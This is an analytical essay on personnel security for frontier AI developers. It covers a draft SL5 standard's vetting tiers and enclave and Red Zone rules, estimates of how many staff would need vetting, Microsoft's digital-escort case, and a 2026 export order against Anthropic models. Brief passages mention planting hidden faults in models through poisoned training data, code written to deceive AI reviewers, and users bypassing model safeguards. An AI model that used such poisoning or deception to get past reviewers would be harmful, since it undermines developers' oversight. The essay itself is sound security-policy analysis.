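The most detailed plan for SL5 is a draft standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 as version 0.1. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that began in March 2025 and includes people from AI companies, data-centre operators and government. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to make the switch within six months of deciding to do so. Contributors to the draft include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information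 security officer, though the contributors don't necessarily endorse the whole text. No law requires companies to follow the standard.

Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, a budget of up to $1 billion, several years to spend and expertise well ahead of anything public. They mainly consider a developer that is close to automating its AI research, and they expect its best models to be worth more for internal research than for sale to customers. This makes it easier to accept a network with no outside connections, which couldn't serve the public. The company would have to run its public products on other machines, with different weights. If it used the same weights, a thief could take them from those less protected machines.

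### A closed network, enclaves and shielded rooms

The SL5 network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can link several sites through encrypted lines. The company uses it to store its "covered models", which are the models it has decided need SL5 protection, along with the research and software that could help a rival build similar ones.

Weight enclaves are isolated parts of this network. Any system that works directly on the weights has to run in one, whether it trains or fine-tunes the model, answers queries or studies the model's internals. Each enclave sits in a single building. It runs only programs that the company has tested and signed, and nobody can write and run code there interactively. A physical limit on outgoing data applies even if every other defence fails, and larger amounts of data have to leave on encrypted storage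 devices.

The third layer consists of the Red Zones. They contain the network's hardware and every place from which a person can use the network, so an office in San Francisco would need one too. The construction rules come from the standards for rooms where US agencies handle compartmented intelligence. The walls block radio signals and muffle speech, and the rules forbid windows unless a safety code requires them. Nobody may use a wireless device inside. People enter through two interlocking doors, which stop anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. Offices with no path to the protected information, called Black Zones, can be in the same building.

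### Five private tiers

The company gives every job one of five sensitivity levels, based on the job's access to covered models and to the systems that protect them. SenL-1 covers jobs with ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 covers weight custodians, who are directly entrusted with the weights. A separate framework document defines the levels in detail. The company reviews each job's level every year and whenever its duties or access change significantly.

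| Level | Checks | Monitoring | Obligations | Rescreening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Disclosure form | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring | Every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form | As at SenL-1 | As at SenL-1 | More often at each level |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | More intensive | Reporting of foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs | More often at each level |
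| SenL-4 | Form, plus interviews with the employee and references | More intensive | Notice of travel, and acceptance of two-person authorisation | More often at each level |
| SenL-5 | As at SenL-4 | Intensive monitoring of work in compartmented systems | Special rules for custodians, and restrictions after leaving | Every 13 months |

Everyone fills in the same kind of disclosure form, which Thiergart and colleagues call a "Private SF-86" after the form the government uses for national security positions. A receptionist at SenL-1 would therefore disclose more than many federal employees in low-risk jobs, who complete a simpler form. But the company can check the answers only against sources that a private employer may lawfully use, so the longer form doesn't necessarily lead to a better investigation.

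Over five years, the company would rescreen a SenL-5 custodian only one more time than a SenL-1 employee (four times rather than three). RAND's 2024 benchmark already calls for extensive screening every six months at SL3 for people with access to weights. The task force relies more on responding to worrying signs between screenings, when the company can immediately rescreen an employee or suspend their access.

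Some of the obligations may be hard to enforce. California bans most non-competes, so a developer there probably couldn't use post-employment restrictions to keep a custodian from joining a rival. The interviews may also cause trouble, because California's disclosure rules for background checks probably apply if an outside firm questions an applicant's references. Thiergart and colleagues list California's privacy and reporting laws, and an Illinois law on biometric data, among their unsolved problems.

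### Fewer custodians, and some new sensitive jobs

Enclaves reduce the number of people who can take the weights because they let people use a model without holding a copy of it. Today, an interpretability researcher might load the full weights into a notebook and explore them. Under the draft, she would write a program on the wider network, wait for the company to test and sign it, and get back a result small enough to pass the limit on outgoing data. She could still study the model's internals but would no longer need a login that lets her copy it. The same arrangement works for people who fine-tune models or run tests on them.

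The custodians who remain are those who can enter an enclave, handle the encryption keys or authorise operations on the weights. Two people must authorise each sensitive operation, and if it involves weights, at least one must be a SenL-5 custodian. The second person could apparently hold a lower level, which would keep the top group small. But a foreign intelligence service might then need to recruit only one person who had passed the deepest check.

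Higher security levels give some people power they didn't have before. Every program that runs in an enclave must be signed, so the staff who test and sign programs need vetting as deep as the custodians'. Someone also has to carry encrypted drives between enclaves when a transfer exceeds the limit, but the drives are useless to a courier who doesn't have the keys.

Reviewing data from outside is another sensitive job. A closed network still needs new text, code and test material, any of which could contain an attack. Thiergart and colleagues require the company to hold this material in a separate staging area while automated tools screen it, and to have people review what the tools flag. A dishonest reviewer could let in training data that plants a hidden fault in the next model. Reviewers could do this without access to the weights, so a company that vetted only its custodians would overlook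 them. Reviewers belong in a high tier, particularly since Thiergart and colleagues concede that existing tools can't reliably catch a skilled attacker's data.

### Researchers who need an escort to their desks

The entry rule for Red Zones undermines the enclaves because it also restricts employees who never go near one. Every access point to the network is in a Red Zone, where visitors need a SenL-5 escort and two authorised people must always be present. The rule covers employees too, so a researcher working outside the enclaves needs either SenL-5, the level meant for weight custodians, or a custodian to watch her all day.

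Read literally, the rule catches most of the technical staff. In a company that uses its best model for everyday research, almost every engineer has to query that model, and can do so only from inside a Red Zone. Querying a model is otherwise among the least dangerous kinds of access. The table compares the draft's rule with a narrower one that would keep the top tier for people who enter the enclaves:

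| Person | Draft read literally | Top tier for enclaves only |
|---|---|---|
| Custodian who enters an enclave | SenL-5 | SenL-5 |
| Technician who repairs enclave machines | SenL-5 or an escort | SenL-5 or an escort |
| Interpretability researcher who sends in signed programs | SenL-5 or an escort | Lower tier |
| Engineer who only queries a covered model | SenL-5 or an escort | Lower tier |
| Outside evaluator on the network | SenL-5 or an escort | Lower tier or an escort |
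| Product engineer in a Black Zone | Lower tier | Lower tier |

Escorts can't solve this for people who work there every day. Suppose twenty SenL-4 researchers share a Red Zone office that stays open day and night because training runs fail at all hours. If escorted people don't count as authorised, the office needs two SenL-5 holders at all times. Covering that one office takes 336 staff hours a week, or nine people working 40 hours each. It is also doubtful that two escorts could follow what twenty researchers are doing.

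The company could instead give all twenty researchers SenL-5. The office would then need no escorts, but the company would have to investigate twenty more people to the deepest standard. If a SenL-5 badge opens the enclave as well as the office, twenty people who previously had no way to reach the weights could also walk up to the machines that hold them. To prevent that, the company would need a second, much shorter list of people allowed into each enclave, which amounts to a sixth tier.

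Thiergart and colleagues probably didn't intend this result. They describe enclaves as a way to control the weights more strictly while supporting research on the wider network, and five tiers would serve little purpose if nearly everyone on that network needed the fifth. The problem seems to arise because the draft substitutes SenL-5 where the government's secure-room standards call for a clearance. But the government has several levels of clearance, and the catalogue of controls the draft builds on lets an organisation admit people who are cleared for the information in the system concerned. Requiring a tier that matches the room's contents would be closer to that rule than requiring the top tier everywhere.

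There is still a case for strict entry rules outside the enclaves. The wider network holds algorithmic secrets, which a researcher can memorize and take out despite any physical security. It also holds the models' outputs, which Thiergart and colleagues want to protect because a rival could use them to train a copy. Anyone alone in a Red Zone could also hide a recorder or tamper with a computer. These dangers justify a background check for everyone who works there, but some justify a deeper check than others. Searches and the presence of a second person address much of the danger from recorders and tampering. Secrets are the better reason for deep vetting, and a researcher who knows most of the training recipe needs it far more than one who tests finished models.

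A developer could require a moderate check for everyone who enters a Red Zone office, much as nuclear power plants do for their protected areas, and require the deepest vetting only for people with dangerous access or knowledge.

### A narrower rule in a later version

A later working version of the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* requires people with unescorted access to weight enclaves to undergo vetting "in proportion to that access". The sentence doesn't mention Red Zones in general or specify SenL-5, so on its own it would let a company give most researchers on the wider network a lighter check.

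However, the same working version's *Security Architecture Overview* still requires SenL-5, with two people present, for unescorted access to Red Zones. The two passages are compatible because the changed one covers how thoroughly to vet people for the enclaves, while this one covers who may enter a room. A researcher outside the enclaves could therefore have a job that requires only moderate vetting but still need an escort to use her computer.

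The standard is an early draft, and Thiergart and colleagues ask for comments on it. A short amendment would fix the problem by requiring SenL-5 for enclaves, a lower tier for other Red Zones, and separate approval for the most valuable secrets. Until the task force adopts something similar, a developer that plans its vetting around the enclaves alone could have too few people cleared to work in its other Red Zones. Following the rule literally would mean investigating many people for reasons that have little to do with what they could steal.

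### Is private vetting enough?

Thiergart and colleagues regard their tiers as the strongest version of a government clearance that private companies can feasibly build, but they doubt that it is strong enough. Their first open question is whether SL5 needs the government's help. They include two-person rules partly because of this doubt, and consider them particularly important when private vetting can't reliably detect a sophisticated adversary.

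They suggest three ways to involve the government, and each would reach different people. Under classified contracts, only staff whose contract work requires classified information would enter the ordinary clearance system. An information-sharing arrangement could reach anyone the government agreed to check, including custodians who do purely commercial work. This arrangement would also fit NSPM-11, which offers willing companies help with vetting. A new law could create a category of vetting for people who protect model weights, but Congress would have to pass it.

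In the later version, the SL5 Task Force describes two routes for people with unescorted access to enclaves:

- **A government partnership**, in which officials would investigate people and decide their cases under existing powers. The task force expects this to give the strongest assurance, but it requires the government to take part and may also need new legal authority. The government's own rules on reinvestigation would replace the 13-month interval.
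- **The private SenL tiers**, which a developer can introduce without the government. The task force believes they would benefit greatly if officials shared information.

Timing is a reason to start with the private route. A company that is to switch to SL5 within six months can't wait until it decides to switch before it starts investigating its custodians. It can run its own vetting tiers in advance and have staff ready. The defence contractors' rules would prevent this because they ban reserves of cleared people. The task force also lets people start work on provisional access while they are being vetted, provided that other controls make up for the missing check, but such an exception would be hard to justify for a custodian.

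Private vetting also makes it easier to keep foreign staff, who ordinarily can't hold a clearance. But a company may struggle to check an employee's life in another country as well as it checks an American's. Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided what would count as equivalent screening for non-citizens and foreign offices. Government officials could help by searching intelligence records without taking over the whole investigation.

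The best arrangement is probably a mixture in which a developer uses private tiers for most of its staff and asks the government to check the custodians, the people who sign enclave programs, and those who know the most valuable secrets. This smaller group would be less likely to overwhelm the investigators. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a more ambitious national programme, with personnel security as one of five areas of work alongside hardware, software, facilities, and support across all of them. The programme would give the government and industry the option of SL5 if it became strategically important.

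### How far developers are from SL5

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter put both companies "at or just below" SL3. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) uses the same words. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully" at that level.

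Anthropic disputed how the newspaper characterised the assessments and said RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report. An outsider can see some of a company's defences, such as its published policies and how its products behave, but would struggle to judge who can approve a transfer of weights or how well the company screens that person. The ratings are therefore better evidence about the companies' overall security than about their vetting. A company could have excellent background checks and still fall short of SL3 because of weak network controls.

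By Anthropic's own account, insiders remain a problem. In its August risk report, as Faisal describes it, the company judged its security inadequate for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It placed sophisticated insiders "out of scope" for its safeguards, along with state hackers who use chains of previously unknown software flaws. The company had made a similar exception for insiders in May 2025, so the gap had lasted at least fifteen months. Anthropic added that no frontier developer met the standard and that it was investing heavily to meet it.

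Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen thinks better protection would require companies to cut their systems off from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict what employees can reach. These measures are close to those in the SL5 draft and could slow the companies' work on new models. Rosen also wants the government to give developers classified threat assessments and specialist help. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, would go further and require the companies to do more.

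Developers may need to be ready before 2028. Constantin quotes the chief executive of the intelligence firm Strider as saying that foreign spies already target large technology companies "in the same way" as countries. The SL5 Task Force acknowledges in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice does not reach SL5. It expects that, without a change of course, AI research will be automated before any developer reaches that level. The models most worth stealing would then exist while many more people could still reach their weights than an enclave would allow.

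A developer near SL3 can't use the short list of custodians from the SL5 draft, because it doesn't yet have the enclaves that make the list short. It has to vet the engineers who can reach the weights through its current systems, including those who will lose access once the enclaves open, because they can still copy the weights until then.

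## How many people would be vetted?

There seems to be no published estimate of how many employees at AI developers would need government vetting. The two closest figures come from earlier research. RAND's benchmark for SL3 limits most access to the weights to about 100 people, and Dean expects the leading US company to have about 2,000 people with access to a large share of its newest secrets. Neither figure covers every role that might need vetting, but a company's headcount and a few assumptions about who does what are enough for a rough total.

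### Headcounts at the largest developers

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. The figures come from its stock-market filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report that Tetley (2026) summarises.

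Counts of Google DeepMind's staff differ. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* gives 4,013 for March 2026, while a blog post from the same month, *Google DeepMind After the Merger* (2026), calls it a 7,600-person division. The blog post is the weaker source, but Revelio's count could be too low if some staff list Google as their employer.

Revelio also puts 42.1 percent of DeepMind's staff in engineering, 35.8 percent in finance and operations, and 22.1 percent in sales and marketing. This breakdown is probably crude, because it has no category for researchers and the sales and marketing share is surprisingly high for a research laboratory. If Revelio counts researchers under engineering, DeepMind has about 1,700 technical staff.

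xAI and Meta's AI division are harder to count because both are parts of larger companies. SpaceX's AI unit, for example, contains the social network X as well as xAI, as Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) notes, so even an exact headcount for the unit would include many people who don't build models.

### Counting each person once

The cleared population is everyone at a developer whose role requires government vetting. To find its size, a company lists the people in each sensitive group, combines the lists and removes the duplicates. Suppose a developer with 5,000 employees has the following groups, all of them invented for illustration:

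- 50 weight custodians
- 300 administrators and security staff, of whom 30 are also custodians
- 700 researchers who know important secrets, of whom 10 are also custodians
- 25 executives and directors, of whom 5 are also researchers

The four groups add up to 1,075, but 45 people belong to two groups and are counted twice. The cleared population is therefore 50 + 300 + 700 + 25 − 30 − 10 − 5 = 1,030, or about 21 percent of the company. This calculation assumes that nobody belongs to three groups. Anyone who did would be counted three times and subtracted three times, once for each pair of groups, so the company would have to add them back.

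The number of new people to vet each year is roughly the cleared population multiplied by the sum of the turnover and growth rates. If 10 percent of the 1,030 cleared people leave in a year, the company needs 103 replacements. If the group also grows by 30 percent, the company needs another 309 people, for a total of about 412 new cases.

The first year is much busier, with 1,442 cases, because the company has to vet everyone already in these jobs as well as the newcomers. Some existing staff may already hold clearances. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Personnel Security Specialist* describes a team that obtains clearances for employees who work on classified programmes. A recent investigation of one of those employees might not need repeating.

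New cases come from internal transfers as well as hiring. An engineer who moves from a product team to the cluster team becomes a new case. An administrator who becomes a custodian has already been vetted and needs another investigation only if custodians face a deeper check.

At 30 percent growth, the cleared population doubles in less than three years. The 412 new cases in the first year become 536 in the second and 696 in the third, so an agency that plans only for the first year's cases will soon fall behind.

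### Three rules for the same company

The total depends heavily on which groups the company includes. The narrowest of the three rules compared here covers three groups: custodians; administrators and security staff; and executives and directors. The middle rule adds a fourth group, researchers who are in none of the other three. The broadest covers everyone who uses the protected network, as the SL5 draft effectively does by putting every computer on that network in a room with strict entry rules. The table is based on an assumed 2,500 network users, including everyone in the four groups.

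| Who needs vetting | People | Share of company | New cases a year | Cases in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custodians, administrators and executives | 345 | 7% | 138 | 483 |
| All four groups | 1,030 | 21% | 412 | 1,442 |
| Everyone on the protected network | 2,500 | 50% | 1,000 | 3,500 |

The middle rule adds 685 people to the narrow one, all of them researchers who could leak a valuable technique from memory. The network rule adds another 1,470, none of whom can copy the weights, weaken the controls that protect them or describe an important secret. They would generate 588 new cases a year, more than all four sensitive groups together. If investigators are scarce, these cases would delay the vetting of people who could do much more harm.

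### Which assumption matters most?

The next table shows how halving or doubling one assumption at a time changes the number of people vetted under the middle rule. The overlaps between roles stay fixed, except that the number of custodians who are also administrators or researchers rises and falls with the number of custodians.

| Assumption | Starting value | Cleared population | New cases a year |
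|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 30% | 1,030 | 258 to 721 |
| Researchers with secrets | 700 | 680 to 1,730 | 272 to 692 |
| Administrators and security staff | 300 | 880 to 1,330 | 352 to 532 |
| Turnover | 10% | 1,030 | 361 to 515 |
| Executives and directors | 25 | 1,018 to 1,055 | 407 to 422 |
| Weight custodians | 50 | 1,025 to 1,040 | 410 to 416 |

The number of researchers has by far the largest effect on how many people hold clearances, and growth has the largest effect on how many cases there are each year. The number of custodians has little effect because 40 of the 50 would need vetting anyway for another reason. Halving the number of custodians would make a company's weights much safer but reduce the number of people vetted by only five.

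Mistakes about overlap also have a limited effect. The total would be 1,075 if the groups didn't overlap at all, and 700 if every custodian, administrator and executive were also one of the 700 researchers.

A company can reduce the number of researchers it vets by dividing its secrets into compartments. In the earlier example of a research group of 600, 12 percent knew more than one part of the training recipe. If the same share of these 700 researchers did, and the company vetted only those 84, its cleared population would fall from 1,030 to 414. That is only 69 more than under the narrow rule, so a company with good compartments can vet its best-informed researchers without adding many people. If a single part of the recipe is valuable enough to justify vetting, though, the reduction is much smaller.

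Growth of 30 percent is low for this industry. Anthropic grew from 940 to 5,300 employees in 21 months, or about 170 percent a year. At that rate, the illustrative company would have about 1,840 new cases a year instead of 412. In an earlier hiring boom, apparently in 2023, Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 within a year and OpenAI from 375 to 770, according to Pasricha in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*.

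However, the number of cleared staff may grow more slowly than the company. A developer that doubles its sales needs more salespeople and support staff, but it doesn't need twice as many people who can copy the weights. A security team should therefore forecast its caseload from hiring plans for the sensitive groups, not from the company's overall growth.

Turnover probably also differs between groups. Google lost two of its best-known researchers within a day of each other in June 2026, when Noam Shazeer, who helped lead its Gemini models, went to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic. Two of Jumper's colleagues on the protein-folding system AlphaFold followed him (Fortune, 2026). A few famous departures don't establish a turnover rate, but 10 percent may be too low for researchers whom rivals want to hire. If 20 percent of the researchers left each year and everyone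 else stayed at 10 percent, the company would have 70 more new cases, or 482 in total.

People who move between developers would add less work if their vetting for one company counted at the next. Federal agencies often accept each other's investigations, and the government could do the same for AI developers. Jumper would then need a decision about his new job, but perhaps not a new investigation.

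Outside workers could also increase the caseload, because contractors come and go more often than employees. Suppose the company adds 100 cloud engineers, technicians and contract programmers to its list, and half of them leave each year. At 30 percent growth, they would add 80 new cases a year, about a fifth as many as the employees do, though there are a tenth as many of them.

### The same sum with real headcounts

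The simplest way to apply the example to real companies is to assume that each has the same proportion of sensitive jobs. The results are rounded to the nearest ten:

| Developer | Headcount | Narrow rule (6.9%) | All four groups (20.6%) | Network rule (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 | 5,300 | 370 | 1,090 | 2,650 |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | 4,500 | 310 | 930 | 2,250 |
| OpenAI, planned for end of 2026 | 8,000 | 550 | 1,650 | 4,000 |
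| Google DeepMind, Revelio's count | 4,013 | 280 | 830 | 2,010 |
| Google DeepMind, blog post's count | 7,600 | 520 | 1,570 | 3,800 |

Under the middle rule, about 2,850 to 4,300 people at the three companies would need vetting. If Meta's AI division and xAI each resembled the illustrative company, together they would add 2,060, for an industry total of roughly 4,900 to 6,400. The total for all five developers would be about 1,600 to 2,100 under the narrow rule and about 11,900 to 15,500 under the network rule.

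These totals are rough because the real proportions surely differ between companies. A company of 8,000 doesn't need nearly twice as many identity administrators as one of 4,500, so the method probably overstates the number at larger companies. Revelio's figures also suggest that half the staff is too high an estimate for the network rule at DeepMind, where about 1,700 people work in engineering, though a good many managers and operations staff might also need network access.

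A payroll count can miss people who have power over a company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that can elect a majority of the board, and a separate company through which seven co-founders would initially hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. The trustees might need vetting even though they are not on the payroll, but there are too few of them to change the total much.

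Companies with similar numbers of cleared staff can have very different numbers of new cases each year. Revelio puts DeepMind's growth in 2026 at 2.5 percent. At that rate, and with 10 percent turnover, DeepMind would have about 100 new cases a year under the middle rule, which covers 830 of its people. Anthropic, with 1,090 people covered, would have about 1,950 if its sensitive groups kept growing as fast as the company has since 2024. OpenAI's plan implies adding 720 people in vetted roles between March and December, not counting replacements for people who leave.

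Some of these people would be difficult for US officials to investigate. According to Revelio, 56.1 percent of DeepMind's staff are in North America and another quarter are in northern Europe. If sensitive jobs are spread evenly across locations, about 470 of the 830 would be in North America. To vet the rest, US officials would need help from other governments, particularly Britain's, since DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

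### A small addition to a large system

For a long time, US officials had only rough estimates of how many people held security clearances. Around 2009 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, cited an estimate of 2.4 million, compared with about 3.2 million in 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Federation's *Total Number of Security Clearances Still Unknown* (2011) notes that an official report in February 2011 was supposed to give the total but didn't. Later that year, the government published a count of more than 4.2 million.

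On any of these figures, vetting staff at five AI developers would add little to the cleared population. Even the network rule would add 15,500 people, well under 1 percent of the total. The 1,030 people vetted at the illustrative company would be about as many as the system administrators the NSA had when Edward Snowden leaked its documents.

The Manhattan Project is a useful comparison because it also tried to keep a new technology from foreign spies. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* discusses the security and staffing a government AI programme on that scale would need. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, roughly twenty times the highest estimate for the five developers under the middle rule. Most of its workers built or ran factories and didn't know its purpose. An AI developer has far fewer people to vet, but a much larger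 share of them understand the technology they work on.

The difficulty of the cases may therefore matter more than their number. According to Just Security, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. If that were true of the 700 researchers in the example, about 490 would have lived abroad, where US investigators have more trouble checking records and interviewing references.

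That figure includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied overseas, so it doesn't show how many would be ineligible for a clearance, though some certainly would be. *Building AI surge capacity* (Institute for Law & AI, 2025) identifies the citizenship requirement and slow clearance decisions as obstacles to bringing outside AI experts into government during a crisis. If a fifth of the 700 researchers were not citizens, 140 would need either a different kind of vetting or different work.

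## Can a developer be split into cleared and uncleared workforces?

A researcher who can't get a security clearance could still work at a frontier AI developer if the company kept cleared and uncleared work apart. Defence contractors routinely employ both kinds of staff. An aircraft maker can have cleared engineers build a secret radar while uncleared colleagues build airliners, and the two groups may rarely need to talk. At an AI developer, most technical staff contribute to the same few models, so the split would separate people who work together every day.

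### Four ways to divide the staff

A company could draw the line in at least four places:

| Form of split | Who is cleared | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team for government customers | Staff who install and support models on classified networks | Finished models and updates | Unclassified fault reports and requests |
| Separate subsidiary | The same kind of team, with its own managers and security officers | Models, software and money from the parent | Unclassified fault reports, and profits |
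| Core around the weights | Custodians, administrators and the people who run training | Code, data and ideas from everyone else | Test results and the model's answers |
| Cleared research site | Everyone who works there | Published research, data and equipment | Models or services for sale |

A government team or subsidiary protects the customer's classified information but not the developer's own secrets, because uncleared researchers still train the model and can reach its weights. A spy among them could also plant a hidden fault in the model before the cleared staff receive it. The cleared staff could test the model, but they couldn't reconstruct every decision made in training it.

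A cleared core is the smallest arrangement that protects the weights themselves, but it needs a constant supply of code from people outside it, and those people need to know whether their code worked. Code and results would cross the boundary of a cleared research site less often, because the people who write the code work inside. But the company would have to clear many more people, and would probably have to build a second set of computers and tools for its uncleared staff.

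### What companies already do

Existing practice follows the first two forms. OpenAI has an Industrial Security team that supports its classified work for the government. It advertised for a personnel specialist to request clearances, brief employees joining classified programmes and debrief those leaving, arrange visits to secure sites, and keep records in the government's databases. Applicants must have Top Secret eligibility and current access to compartmented intelligence. The advertisement describes a "high-volume" caseload, so the team probably handles more than a handful of people, but the duties all concern government programmes and do not include clearing researchers to train commercial models.

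Other companies have similar arrangements. In June 2025 Anthropic introduced versions of Claude for US national security agencies, available only to people who work in classified environments. Amazon has run a separate cloud for Top Secret data since 2014, and Google sells to the government through a subsidiary, Google Public Sector. These companies can keep classified information among cleared staff while selling to everyone else, but this is weak evidence that they could divide their core research, because the technology mostly flows one way, from uncleared developers to cleared users.

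Export controls provide a closer precedent, since they can divide people who work on the same product. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department looks for six things in a technology control plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. A semiconductor company with such a plan can have a foreign engineer work on a chip without giving her access to its most sensitive files. If she needs a licence to see them, the company applies for her individually, includes her résumé, and keeps her away from the controlled work until the department decides. Nationals of some partner countries can see certain technology without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.

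Such a company separates its staff by which files they can open, and the separation changes as licences are granted. This works best when most of a person's job doesn't require the controlled files. But a researcher who improves a frontier model's training recipe may need the most sensitive files every day.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

The best-documented attempt to let uncleared experts work on protected systems went badly wrong. In July 2025 the American investigative news organisation ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain Defense Department computer systems. The department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents, but much of Microsoft's technical staff worked in India, China and the European Union.

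Microsoft's solution was to hire "digital escorts", people in the United States who held security clearances and took instructions from the foreign engineers. An engineer briefly described a job, such as changing a firewall or installing a fix, and the escort then pasted the engineer's commands into the government's cloud. The data there was unclassified but extremely sensitive, and some of it directly supported military operations.

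The foreign engineers chose the commands, and the escorts often knew too little to judge them. One escort told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell." Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system, said an escort would have no idea if a file called "fix_servers.sh" did something harmful. Microsoft and the Pentagon's computing agency both defended the arrangement on the grounds that the engineers never touched the system themselves.

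A former Microsoft employee involved in the company's security strategy told an executive that the escort arrangement was too risky. Around 2016, when Microsoft asked contacts at Lockheed Martin to recruit escorts, the project manager there warned that the pay was too low to attract people with the "right eyes" for the job. Microsoft said it trained the escorts to protect data and prevent harm. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the concept, said audit logs and other safeguards left minimal risk. Logs can help investigators after an attack, but they would not have stopped an escort from pasting in a command that wiped a server.

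Oversight failed too. Microsoft said it had disclosed the escorts to the government, yet several former defence and intelligence officials had never heard of them, and the Pentagon's computing agency didn't know about them until ProPublica asked. ProPublica later obtained the security plan Microsoft submitted in 2025 and found no mention of foreign engineers or operations in China. FDD, a Washington think tank, called the plan's account of the escorts vague (FDD, 2025). Officials who read it could have approved the arrangement without realising that the escorts were accompanying foreign engineers.

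Soon after the story became public, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers from any country should never maintain or access the department's systems, ProPublica reported. Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for the department's cloud and considered doing the same for other government customers that ProPublica had found were receiving similar support. In August the Pentagon sent Microsoft a letter of concern about a "breach of trust" and began investigating whether any of the engineers had compromised national security, according to ProPublica. In December Congress used the annual defence law to ban access from China and other adversary countries.

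The escorts' clearances may have been sound. An investigator had checked whether each escort was likely to betray the government, but nobody had made sure that the escorts could recognise an attack by someone else. An AI developer would repeat the mistake if it asked a cleared security guard, or a cleared engineer from an unrelated team, to approve changes to its training code. The ban on foreign engineers removes one source of dangerous commands, but American engineers can also write harmful scripts, and the ban doesn't make the remaining supervisors better at spotting them.

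### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic had to divide its own staff with almost no notice. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

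The order arose from concerns about the models' users, not from anything an employee had done. Amazon had warned the government that users could get round the models' safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might exploit the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic replied that the government had described only a narrow bypass, which had found minor software flaws that other public models could find too. The rule was written for users of a public product, but it also shut out some of the people who had built it.

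Nearly a week after the government acted, many Anthropic employees still had little idea why, according to NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*. Just Security cites a report by The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at American developers from frontier models, but dropped the idea from a June executive order after the industry objected.

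On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its foreign employees without a licence (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The exemption also covered more than 100 approved American institutions and their foreign staff (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). But the letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 plus extra safeguards, so for four days foreign employees needed a licence for the safer version but not for the more dangerous one.

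The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the models went offline, and customers regained access the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick had reserved the right to change the licence requirements again.

The legal basis for the order was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two new steps, treating an AI model itself as controlled technology and treating access to it as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department had advised that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The law firm warns that, on a broad reading, a company might need licences for foreign employees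 who develop or maintain its AI infrastructure. A narrower reading is that the government was worried only about what these particular models could produce.

The episode is a poor model for a lasting split because the first letter excluded Anthropic's foreign staff as a group and the second readmitted them the same way, regardless of their individual records. Vetting could have helped only if someone had done it before the order arrived.

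Export controls and clearance rules also divide staff differently. Export law generally treats a permanent resident like a citizen, while a clearance normally requires citizenship. A German researcher with a green card might therefore be allowed to use a controlled model but unable to join a classified project. A developer needs a current list of who may use each system under each rule, and internal tools that enforce it for each person.

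### One code change, step by step

The hardest problem for a cleared core is safely using code written outside it. Suppose an uncleared engineer has rewritten the data loader, the program that feeds text to the chips during training. Her version is 400 lines long and makes training 5 percent faster. The company wants to use it in the next large training run, which will take place in an enclave like those in the SL5 draft.

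**Review.** If the engineer works outside the closed network, her code has to enter through the staging area for outside material. Automated tools screen it, and then a cleared reviewer reads it. The reviewer can follow the 400 lines but may rely on the engineer's explanation of why an odd-looking step is necessary, since she knows the loader best. The code may also use thousands of lines written by other people. An AI model can help read them, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may write code that deceives AI reviewers as well.

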